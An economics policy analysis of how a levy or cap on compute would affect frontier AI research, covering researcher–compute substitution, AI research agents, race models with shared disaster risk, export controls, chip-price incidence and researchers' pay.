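The last row uses local wages for skilled workers to try to avoid confounding. Better research methods could raise both researchers' wages and the amount of compute each researcher can use, which would look like substitution. Better methods should not affect local wages for skilled workers, but those wages probably also rose over the decade, so they may share the trend that causes the confounding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a related problem with estimates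 of the returns to research effort. Compute and software progress grew together, so these estimates can wrongly attribute gains from additional compute to research.

In the second version, a levy would harm research less than a σ of zero suggests, because compute per researcher changes in proportion to training compute. If a levy led every developer to use 10% less compute for training, useful experiments would also shrink by 10%, so each researcher could run as many as before with 10% less compute. A laboratory that paid the levy alone could do the same only by letting its models fall behind its rivals' in size.

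### Earlier estimates and better tests

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used research results instead of prices. They collected data on 151 computer-vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021, and their pooled estimate uses 136 observations. They measured how much each model improved on the models that researchers treated as baselines at the time, and related that improvement to the compute used and the quality of the research team. They estimated team quality with a neural network trained to predict citations from authors' track records.

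Their results imply that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend between 29% and 44% of its research money on compute. When they allowed σ to vary, the estimates clustered tightly around 1. But their method approximates the production function near σ = 1, so it is least reliable if the true value is far from 1. The experiments were also very small by today's standards. Compute later made up over 70% of what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on staff and research compute. If σ had been 1 and research methods had stayed the same, cheaper chips would have left compute's share unchanged. The rise could mean that σ is above 1, or only that training large language models needs more compute than computer vision did.

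Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive because of the quality of the data and because it is still unclear whether larger models require larger experiments. They propose three improvements.

- A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of researcher time and experimental compute. This would remove the problem of shared trends, but it is expensive.
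- It could vary AI labour instead of human labour in the same experiment, at lower cost.
- It could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The survey is the cheapest option and could be run immediately, but it might not be precise enough. For a laboratory that spends 70% of its research budget on compute, the production function from the previous section implies that doubling researchers alone raises the amount of research by 13% if σ is 0.3, 23% if σ is 1 and 27% if σ is 2.5. Managers might be able to tell 13% from 25% but are unlikely to tell 23% from 27%, so a survey could rule out a very low σ without showing whether σ is above 1.

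Companies have a commercial reason to keep their compute-allocation figures private. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the sensitivity of these figures as high because they reveal a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. It suggests software that labels each job on a computing cluster by purpose. However, companies organise research differently, so their categories might not match.

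### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. That assumption no longer holds at a company like Anthropic, with tens of thousands of AI agents at work on its research and engineering. In their model of what happens next, the laboratory's labour becomes

L = H + AK_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Compute now buys labour as well as experiments.

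If a laboratory gets its extra research labour from AI systems, a levy therefore raises the cost of that labour and the cost of experiments by the same percentage. Their relative price doesn't change, so the laboratory has no reason to replace one with the other. It can avoid the levy only by moving work from AI systems back to people. Automation also increases the laboratory's exposure to the levy. If the example laboratory replaced half of its $30 million staff bill with the same spending on AI agents, compute would make up 85% of its costs, and a 10% levy would raise the cost of research by 8.5% instead of 7%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

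How easily people can take over from AI systems depends on which tasks those systems can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can perform. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and X the total AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. The outcome depends on whether α is above or below a threshold:

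α* = X/(H + X)

Suppose AI can do 80% of tasks and a laboratory has 1,000 researchers. If its compute supplies the equivalent of 3,000 more, the threshold is 75% (3,000 of 4,000). Because AI can do more than that share of tasks, there isn't enough AI labour to cover them all, and people do some of them too. If a levy removes 100 researcher-equivalents of AI labour, hiring 100 more people fully replaces it.

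With 9,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labour, the threshold rises to 90%. All the people now do work that AI can't, and human and AI labour are complements. As AI labour shrinks towards 4,000, each further cut takes more people to offset. At 4,000, the two become perfect substitutes again. In this model, a severe cut in compute can therefore make substitution easier, which a constant σ can't represent.

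Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for the region where researchers and compute are complements. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, not from data on AI research. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right.

Once AI labour becomes abundant, the effect of limited compute depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a production function with a σ of about 0.83. Even unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because experiments would hold it back. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.3 would lower that ceiling to about 1.35 times the current pace. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A cap on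 experimental compute would therefore slow automated research much more if σ is low than if it is high.

### What slower compute growth does to progress

If algorithmic progress needs compute, a limit on compute slows that progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the size of this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

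Their argument has three steps.

1. A model's time horizon depends on A × T, the efficiency of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × K^λ. The exponent λ measures the returns to experimental compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment period, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
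3. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving one halves the other.

The main model leaves out researchers. The stated reason is that compute is the main bottleneck, an assumption that rules out AI labour alone speeding up progress. In a version that adds human researchers with a σ of 1, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation seems to swap the weights of researchers and compute. It gives researchers a weight of 0.67, but a summary of its source, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives that weight to compute. Correcting the swap changes the result only slightly, to about 47% or 48%.

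Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. In both families, time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The test supports the link between compute and capability when algorithms are held fixed, but it can't show whether algorithmic progress needs compute, which is the more contested assumption.

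They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would succeed at month-long tasks in 50% of attempts in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years for success in 80% of attempts.

This forecast assumes that time horizons double every seven months, their average rate from 2019 to 2025, but METR's revised figures show a doubling every 131 days since 2023, as Tadepalli notes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the horizon of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If horizons continued to double every 131 days, they would reach a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. This extrapolation is also uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

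The acceleration also weakens the theory, which derives its proportional rule from the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates. If horizons now grow faster without a matching acceleration in compute, something else is contributing, possibly AI research labour. The compute projection, from September 2025, is also old for this industry, but its main claim, a slowdown from 2028, remains untested.

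A levy at a fixed rate would lower the amount of compute once, rather than halve its growth, and growth could then continue from the lower level. In the worked example, a 10% levy cut the laboratory's compute by 11.4% to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the cut would delay progress by about one to two months in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The multi-year delays require a rule that keeps compute growing more slowly, such as a fixed cap or a levy that rises every year.

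### Chinese developers under export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the rules several times since. The controls made compute scarcer for Chinese developers for reasons unrelated to their research methods. Whitfill and Wu's data lack this kind of variation.

DeepSeek is the best-known case. According to its December 2024 technical report, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers saved compute by using lower-precision arithmetic and a design that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. They also wrote software to work around the H800's slower links between chips. This suggests that skilled labour can replace some compute.

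DeepSeek's example doesn't show how much compute researchers can replace. Algorithms were improving everywhere, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A developer that matches a rival's model a year later should therefore need far less compute, with or without export controls. DeepSeek could also build on published research from American laboratories, which saved it compute and researchers' time. Its chip-hour count excludes earlier research and experiments. If its engineers needed many experiments to find their savings, they replaced training compute partly with compute for experiments.

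Estimating σ also requires knowing the cost of one more unit of compute, which is hard to measure when export controls limit quantities. A company that can't buy enough chips at any legal price faces a higher cost than the rental price suggests. Stockpiled chips, smuggling and rented data centres abroad reduce the shortage by an unknown amount. Whitfill and Wu include DeepSeek for only two years and use rental prices for it, so their estimate captures little of the controls' effect on the cost of compute.

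Company accounts weakly suggest that it is difficult to replace compute with researchers. If σ were well above 1, scarce chips and comparatively low Chinese salaries should both have shifted spending towards staff. Yet in 2025 compute took about 75% of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 72% of Z.ai's. Final training runs used only a small part of that compute, so both companies kept paying for experiments and other research despite the controls. But no large American developer publishes matching figures, so it is unclear whether these shares are high or low.

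### Safety research and capability research

No study estimates σ separately for safety research. Whitfill and Wu's data don't separate safety research from other research, and the computer-vision papers measure only performance. The table compares four kinds of safety work by what they involve, and its last column is a judgement.

| Kind of work | What it uses compute for | Could extra researchers replace the compute? |
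|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work | Little or nothing | There is little to replace |
| Interpretability | Running a model, recording its internal activity and training tools to analyse it | Partly, by studying smaller models |
| Evaluations | Running a model many times, often on long tasks | Partly, by designing more informative tests |
| Large training experiments | Training or retraining large models to test a safety method | Hardly, if the result depends on scale |

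A small compute bill doesn't imply a high σ. A theorist who rents no chips pays no levy, whatever σ is. An evaluation team may spend less on compute than a training team and still be unable to replace it, because testing a new model requires running it. Each test becomes more expensive as models grow and their tasks get longer, just as frontier experiments do in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Evaluation also has high staff costs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks so it can measure how long they take people, which it can't learn by running the model more often.

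Interpretability researchers can often develop a method on a small model, but someone still has to check that it works on a large one. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its small Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much compute as training the nine-billion-parameter version. Comparable tools for a frontier model could cost more than most academic groups can afford.

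Automation is likely to make safety research more dependent on compute. At Anthropic, safety's share of compute was twice as high in research that AI systems did on their own as in research overall. Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute may therefore become less accurate as AI agents take over work from people.

The missing estimate matters because a levy could shift researchers towards either safety or capability work. In the earlier example, the safety programme and the capability research have compute shares of 40% and 72%, and both have a cost response of 1.5. If σ is 0.3 for safety and 2.5 for capability, a 10% levy reduces safety staff by about 5% and increases capability staff by about 7%. If the σ values are swapped, safety staff grow by 4% and capability staff shrink by almost 9%.

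## How rival developers divide spending when compute costs more

The calculations so far treated each laboratory separately, but a laboratory in a race also has to consider its rivals, because compute it uses for safety can't go into a better model. Two game-theory models of this choice apply directly to compute policy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets developers buy as much compute as they want at a given price, which suits the study of a levy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a fixed stock of resources, which is closer to a cap.

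### A contest with a shared disaster

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute at price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

P = B × X_p^β

S = A × X_s^α × P^(−θ)

P is the performance of the developer's AI system. S is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so S = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance. A and B are productivity constants. The compute elasticity α is the percentage gain in safety from 1% more compute spent on safety, and β is the percentage gain in performance from 1% more compute spent on performance. The trade-off parameter θ is the percentage by which S falls when performance rises by 1%. It is positive if more capable systems are harder to make safe, but it can be zero or negative where customers buy only products that are both capable and safe, as with self-driving cars.

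A developer's chance of winning the prize, q, is its share of the combined performance of all developers. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each developer a further amount d. With the prize worth 1, and z as the probability that nobody causes a disaster, each developer maximises

z × q − (1 − z) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

A developer that improves its system's performance gains at its rivals' expense, and those rivals bear part of the added danger. Each developer therefore pursues performance harder than would be best for the developers as a group.

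### When dearer compute makes a disaster less likely

Jensen and colleagues conclude that, when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β, meaning that performance scales faster than safety. The paper's introduction reverses the inequality, but the formal claim and the algebra both match the version given here. They tested the claim numerically for many combinations of parameters but did not prove it.

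For example, suppose a developer doubles its compute for both purposes. This multiplies S by 2^(α−θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, S rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% when θ is 1.5. At the higher θ, the developer becomes more dangerous as it grows, despite doubling its safety compute. In that case, a levy that shrinks both uses of compute makes the developer safer.

The table shows one case where the condition holds and one where it fails. The results come from solving the equations for two identical developers and a levy that doubles the price of compute. Both elasticities are 0.5, as in the paper's illustration. The other values are assumptions: each developer loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth, and each starts with odds of 19 to 1.

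| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety | −45% | −53% |
| Compute for performance | −52% | −46% |
| Safety's share of compute | 26% → 29% | 35% → 32% |
| Total spending on compute, with the levy | +0.3% | +2% |
| Probability of a disaster | 9.8% → 10.9% | 9.8% → 9.0% |

Safety research loses about half its compute in both cases. Total spending hardly changes, because the value of the prize largely determines how much rivals spend to win it. This corresponds to a cost response close to 1 in the single-laboratory calculation.

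Safety's share of compute is a misleading guide to danger here because it rises and falls with the likelihood of a disaster. When systems are safer, additional safety work removes less risk, so developers give it a smaller share. A funder who cares about safety research and a regulator who cares about disasters would therefore judge the same levy differently. If θ is 1.5, for example, the levy cuts the compute used for safety by more than half but leaves the world slightly safer.

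Even a 10% levy raises or lowers the probability of a disaster by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ. They cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but that result is better evidence about α and β than about θ. The condition is easier to meet if safety responds less to compute than performance does. For example, with α at 0.25 and β at 0.5, any θ above 0.5 meets it.

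### Exemptions and subsidies for one developer

A levy that exempts one developer gives it the same kind of advantage as a subsidy. In the model, a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it very unlikely. If one developer's compute is almost free, its rivals can't compete, and it can shift spending from performance to safety. Jensen and colleagues note that this result depends on a prize of fixed size. A developer that also values performance for its own sake would keep trying to improve it after its rivals had dropped out.

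For moderate subsidies, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive at performance research as the other, and halve the price of compute for one of them. When θ is low, helping the stronger developer is worse, because the wider gap leads the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is higher, helping the stronger developer is better, because that developer then faces less pressure from its rival. At the highest values of θ they consider, no subsidy is best. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

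Subsidising the developer that worries more about safety does not reliably reduce risk. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety takes almost no effort. When their beliefs about that effort are closer, the subsidy can push the less careful rival to take more risk to catch up. If the two differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because the more worried one won't sacrifice as much safety to compete.

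These results count against a levy that exempts smaller developers on the assumption that more competition is safer. In his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He expects more from discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

### Why the number of developers matters

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the researchers call doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed.

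More resources for every firm always bring AGI forward. Whether they raise or lower conditional risk, the probability of doom if a firm reaches AGI, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Below that value, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, while above it firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. In its model, a worse catastrophe makes racing rational under a wider range of conditions.

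When few firms compete, extra resources can lower the risk AGI poses if it is built, because firms can work on both speed and safety. Restricting those resources can therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. When many firms compete, they use extra resources to race more recklessly, so a restriction makes AGI both later and safer.

One plausible reason for the change of sign is that the value of delay depends on how many firms are competing. In a crowded market, a firm expects the arrival of AGI to be bad for it, so it has some reason to hold back. If its rivals have ample resources, however, AGI will arrive soon anyway, and holding back gains little time. With few firms, a firm expects the arrival of AGI to be good for it, so it has reason to speed up. Once AGI is already near, more speed adds less, and extra resources are better spent on safety.

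A restriction can raise the risk of doom conditional on AGI being built and still lower the total risk. Suppose a restriction in a concentrated market raises that conditional risk from 10% to 11% but lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 60% to 50%. The probability of doom within the ten years then falls from 6% to 5.5%. What happens after the ten years determines whether the restriction prevented some of that risk or only postponed it.

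A levy could also drive weaker developers out of the race, in which case those that remain put a larger share of their resources into safety. But once the market is below the critical size, raising the levy further increases conditional risk. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of only taxing or restricting resources.

The cutoff depends on how firms value winning and survival, so counting laboratories isn't enough to tell which side of it the industry is on. Public statements don't settle the question either, because a company can expect to gain from AGI and still prefer a slower race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did.

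### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the incentives to race among three laboratories during a takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from data.

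A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least

Nδ + κ(N−1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and δ is the monthly discount rate. π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. At Gan's value of κ, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

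| Reason to refuse a month of delay | Formula | Size (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory discounts later payoffs | δ | 0.25 |
| Part of the hazard falls on rivals | (N−1)δ | 0.50 |
| A delay lowers the odds of winning the prize | κ(N−1)π | 7.5 |

The common rule counts only the first of these, so racing laboratories demand a safety gain 33 times as large before they slow down. The 7.5% comes from calibration rather than measurement. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would use half their compute for research, and attributed to the contest whatever the other two reasons can't explain.

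The contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order in which the forces behind that risk are removed, because they multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If laboratories already count all the hazard that their own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. The claim that the prize is the main cause of the race therefore depends on assuming that the danger is high.

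Gan's model does not include a price for compute, but its contest formula can still be applied to levies. In the formula, the odds of winning depend only on differences in arrival dates. A levy that delays every laboratory equally therefore doesn't change how much each can improve its odds by speeding up. Such a levy slows the race by making compute scarcer, without making restraint more attractive.

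A tax could in principle cancel the gain from speed, but it would have to be very large. At the pace of the common rule, each laboratory gains 2.75% of its expected final value for every month it saves and loses less than 0.1% from its own share of the added hazard. The tax would have to take the difference of about 2.7%, which is roughly $13 billion per month saved for a laboratory with an expected value of $500 billion. By comparison, a 10% levy on everything Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost it about $0.9 billion.

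Devoting more compute to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe in this model, but competition offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, a month of delay reduces the danger by less, so the laboratories raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under the common rule.

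The share of compute for capability research rises from 11% with two laboratories to 50% with three and 95% with four. Gan gives each new laboratory its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, but both models support the same conclusion. Gan assumes that total hazard at a given research share does not grow with the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard, research shares can fall as rivals enter, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

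### Staff, money, customers and time

Jensen and colleagues assume a single input, so a levy raises the cost of safety and performance equally. In practice, developers also use researchers' time, which the levy doesn't tax, and safety research may rely on it more than performance research does. Exempting safety compute is the clearest way to test the assumption. If the levy in the worked example doubles only the price of performance compute, the probability of a disaster falls to 8.8% when θ is 0.5, instead of rising to 10.9%. When θ is 1.5, it falls to 7.6%. An exemption can therefore reverse the harmful result, provided that developers don't relabel capability work as safety work. A safety programme that uses less compute is partly shielded from the levy even without an exemption.

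The two models make opposite assumptions about whether a developer's budget is limited. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fix each firm's resources, so a firm can't borrow to replace what a levy takes. But if investors make up the loss, neither resources nor safety work falls. Jensen assumes that developers can pay for any purchase the prize justifies. But a developer that has run out of cash can't do this, and it may cut safety first if safety gets only what is left after capability research.

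Real companies can sell a second-best model to customers, whereas the runner-up in Jensen's model earns nothing. In Gan's calibration, lowering the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value cuts capability research from 50% to 8% of compute and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. Customers who refuse unsafe products also lower θ, and if they lower it enough, more expensive compute makes a disaster more likely in Jensen's model.

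Unlike these models, Fudenberg and Koh's lets developers watch their rivals and respond. It has two firms whose progress adds to a common danger. If each sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither continues beyond a certain level of technology. If they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. A tax on training compute would require developers to report how much they use, and publishing those reports might slow a race more than the tax itself. But faster detection doesn't always help, because it can also lead firms to wait for a rival to stop first.

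*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tests whether faster safety progress would end a race between two firms. In its model, the safety threshold rises at a steady rate. In one version, both firms continuing to race remains a possible outcome even when safety progresses at almost the maximum pace of development. Using a levy to fund safety research would not by itself stop such a race.

### A levy in one country

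Opponents of national rules argue that untaxed rivals abroad would pull ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. To test part of this argument, the next table doubles the price of compute for one of the two developers in the worked example and leaves the other untaxed.

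| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed developer's compute | −51% | −50% |
| Untaxed developer's compute | −3% | −2% |
| Taxed developer's chance of winning, if there is no disaster | 50% → 41% | 50% → 43% |
| Probability of a disaster, no levy | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Levy on one developer | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| Levy on both | 10.9% | 9.0% |

When only one of two rival developers pays a compute levy, the untaxed developer is more likely to win. It doesn't buy more compute, because its rival is weaker and it can compete slightly less hard. The levy has about half the effect on risk that it would have if both paid.

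Gan finds a similar result when only one of three laboratories restrains itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. But when the prize is small relative to the rest of a laboratory's value, a modest cut by one laboratory makes the others speed up.

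Both calculations assume that developers stay where they are, but a taxed developer could rent compute or move its research abroad, which limits how much a national levy can do. If moving adds 15% to the cost of compute, no levy can raise the developer's compute costs by more than 15% for long. At a higher rate, the developer leaves, the government collects nothing, and the race continues elsewhere with about the same funding for safety and capability research as under a 15% levy. If moving costs nothing, the probability of a disaster returns to 9.8% in both columns.

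How easily developers can avoid a levy depends on its design. A charge on chips located in a country misses any compute that developers rent abroad. If the charge applies to the developer wherever its chips are, the developer can avoid it only by moving the company or its research business. A condition on selling AI services in a large market would be even harder to avoid, because the developer would lose customers by leaving. Long cloud contracts delay relocation, but a fast-growing company can soon place most of its new capacity elsewhere.

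Other governments may not introduce their own levies. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries have an incentive to regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the choice between accelerating AGI development and holding back, and its results suggest that countries' incentives will keep favouring acceleration. In another RAND model, economic growth from AI can turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. If that happens, the nine-point loss in the taxed developer's chance of winning understates the harm to its country, because the money for its next round of research would also shrink.

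## Effects through chip prices, wages and growth

The calculations so far held researchers' pay and the pre-levy price of chips constant. A levy on the whole industry would change both, because frontier developers buy so many chips and hire so many researchers. It would also change company profits, the wealth of people who own AI shares and, eventually, economic growth. Economists call such indirect changes general equilibrium effects. They can affect even safety researchers who pay no levy, such as a university group that rents a few chips.

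### Chip prices

The incidence of a tax is how its cost is divided between buyers and sellers after prices adjust. If chip makers and cloud companies can't quickly change how much compute they supply, a tax on frontier research lowers demand, and they have to cut their pre-tax prices until other users take the spare capacity. Frontier developers then pay the tax on top of a lower price, and users who don't owe the tax get cheaper compute.

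Let m be the share of compute purchases that the levy covers. Let e_S be the percentage by which suppliers expand supply when the price rises by 1%. Let e_T and e_U be the percentages by which taxed and untaxed users cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. Supply and demand must change by the same amount, so for a small levy τ

change in the pre-levy price = −m·e_T·τ / [e_S + m·e_T + (1−m)·e_U]

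The table applies this to a 10% levy on 30% of purchases, with e_T and e_U both equal to 1. The 30% is a guess. I set it below the largest developers' share of the world's AI compute because they use part of that compute to serve customers.

| Supply elasticity (e_S) | Price for exempt users | Price for taxed users | Exempt users' compute | Taxed users' compute | Part of the levy that suppliers bear |
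|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | −3% | +7% | +3% | −7% | all |
| 1 | −1.5% | +8.5% | +1.5% | −8.5% | half |
| 5 | −0.5% | +9.5% | +0.5% | −9.5% | a sixth |

With fixed supply, suppliers lose as much as the government collects, and exempt users gain what taxed users lose. The laboratory in the earlier example would see its compute price rise by 7% instead of 10%, so its net research resources would fall by about 7.4% instead of 10.5%. If the levy instead made the taxed price double the exempt price, the exempt price would fall by 15% and frontier developers would pay 70% more.

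If a levy instead applies to every user and the supply of chips is fixed, the pre-levy price falls until users pay what they paid before, so nobody does less research. The government's revenue comes entirely from chip owners. A levy therefore slows frontier research in the short run only if it applies differently to frontier research than to other uses of the same chips.

The gain for outside safety researchers is small. If a non-profit group spends 40% of its budget on compute, a 3% discount makes its research 1.2% cheaper. Frontier developers would get the same discount on any compute the levy exempts. A levy on training alone would exempt the inference compute that runs their AI research agents.

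How long the discount lasts depends on how quickly chip production adjusts. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, includes several limits on chip supply. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, and the chip stock depreciates by about 30% a year through wear and obsolescence. The cost of expanding the stock also rises steeply with the speed of expansion. When the stock is growing very fast, the model's cost formula implies a supply elasticity below 1, which puts the industry between the first two rows of the table.

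Over several years, chip makers would build fewer factories and the discount would shrink. Exempt users could eventually pay more for a given amount of computation than they would have without the levy. In GATE, chips improve faster when companies spend more on hardware research, so this could happen if lower sales led chip designers to cut that research.

Recent events support the assumption that supply adjusts slowly, but they are weaker evidence about who would bear a levy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised some memory-chip prices by up to 60% since September, as demand from AI data centres exceeded supply. Makers of phones and personal computers compete for much of the same factory capacity, so AI demand raised their costs too. Weaker demand from frontier developers should lower these prices.

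Charges on AI chips have so far provided little evidence of how such charges affect prices. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. A seller would have to raise its price by 17.6% to keep the same revenue per chip after the payment. But Chinese authorities discouraged purchases and Nvidia sold few of the chips, so there is little price data. The 25% tariff that the United States placed on some advanced chips in January 2026 exempted those for American data centres, where much frontier training takes place.

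Evidence from past tariffs suggests that suppliers may not cut their prices much when one country taxes their goods. The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in 2019 that American buyers bore almost the whole cost of the 2018 tariffs. A supplier that can sell abroad has little reason to cut its price for a taxed market. A levy in one country would therefore resemble the last row of the table, while a levy in all the main markets would be closer to the first.

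The formula also assumes that many sellers compete and that prices balance supply and demand, but neither is quite true of AI chips. A dominant seller that has a constant cost per chip and faces a straight-line demand curve absorbs half of a fixed charge per chip, even if it can easily produce more. Where cloud companies ration scarce chips at list prices, weaker demand shortens the queue before it lowers the price. An outside safety group would then get its chips sooner, but at the same price.

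### Researchers' pay

A levy that leads laboratories to employ fewer capability researchers could make safety researchers cheaper to hire. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data on the wages of scientific staff to study the opposite case, in which a government adds money to research. Because most research spending went on salaries and the number of researchers barely responded to pay, a significant part of any extra government money went to higher wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose fields are close to defence.

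Goolsbee estimates that conventional studies may have overstated the effect of research policy by 30% to 50% because they ignored this rise in pay. If so, 23% to 33% of the extra money bought no additional research. By the same reasoning, a $100 million cut in spending would reduce research by only $67 million to $77 million, because lower pay would absorb the rest.

The reverse case needs two corrections before it applies to a compute levy. First, salaries made up most of the spending Goolsbee studied, but they may be less than a third of a frontier laboratory's research budget, so lower pay would offset less of the loss. Second, a levy can increase demand for researchers instead of reducing it. In the single-laboratory formulas, this happens if the elasticity of substitution (σ) exceeds the cost response (η). Capability teams would then try to replace compute with people, which would make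 safety researchers more expensive.

Let e_L be the percentage by which the supply of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If all laboratories respond like the one in the worked example, and the price of compute rises by the full levy, then

change in pay = s(σ−η)τ / [e_L + sσ + (1−s)η]

The numerator is how much demand for researchers would change if pay stayed the same. The denominator measures how strongly supply and demand respond to pay. The table again uses a compute share (s) of 70%, a cost response of 1.5 and a 10% levy.

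| Supply elasticity of researchers (e_L) | Change in pay, σ = 0.3 | Change in pay, σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed number of researchers) | −12.7% | +3.2% |
| 0.5 | −7.2% | +2.6% |
| 2 | −3.2% | +1.7% |

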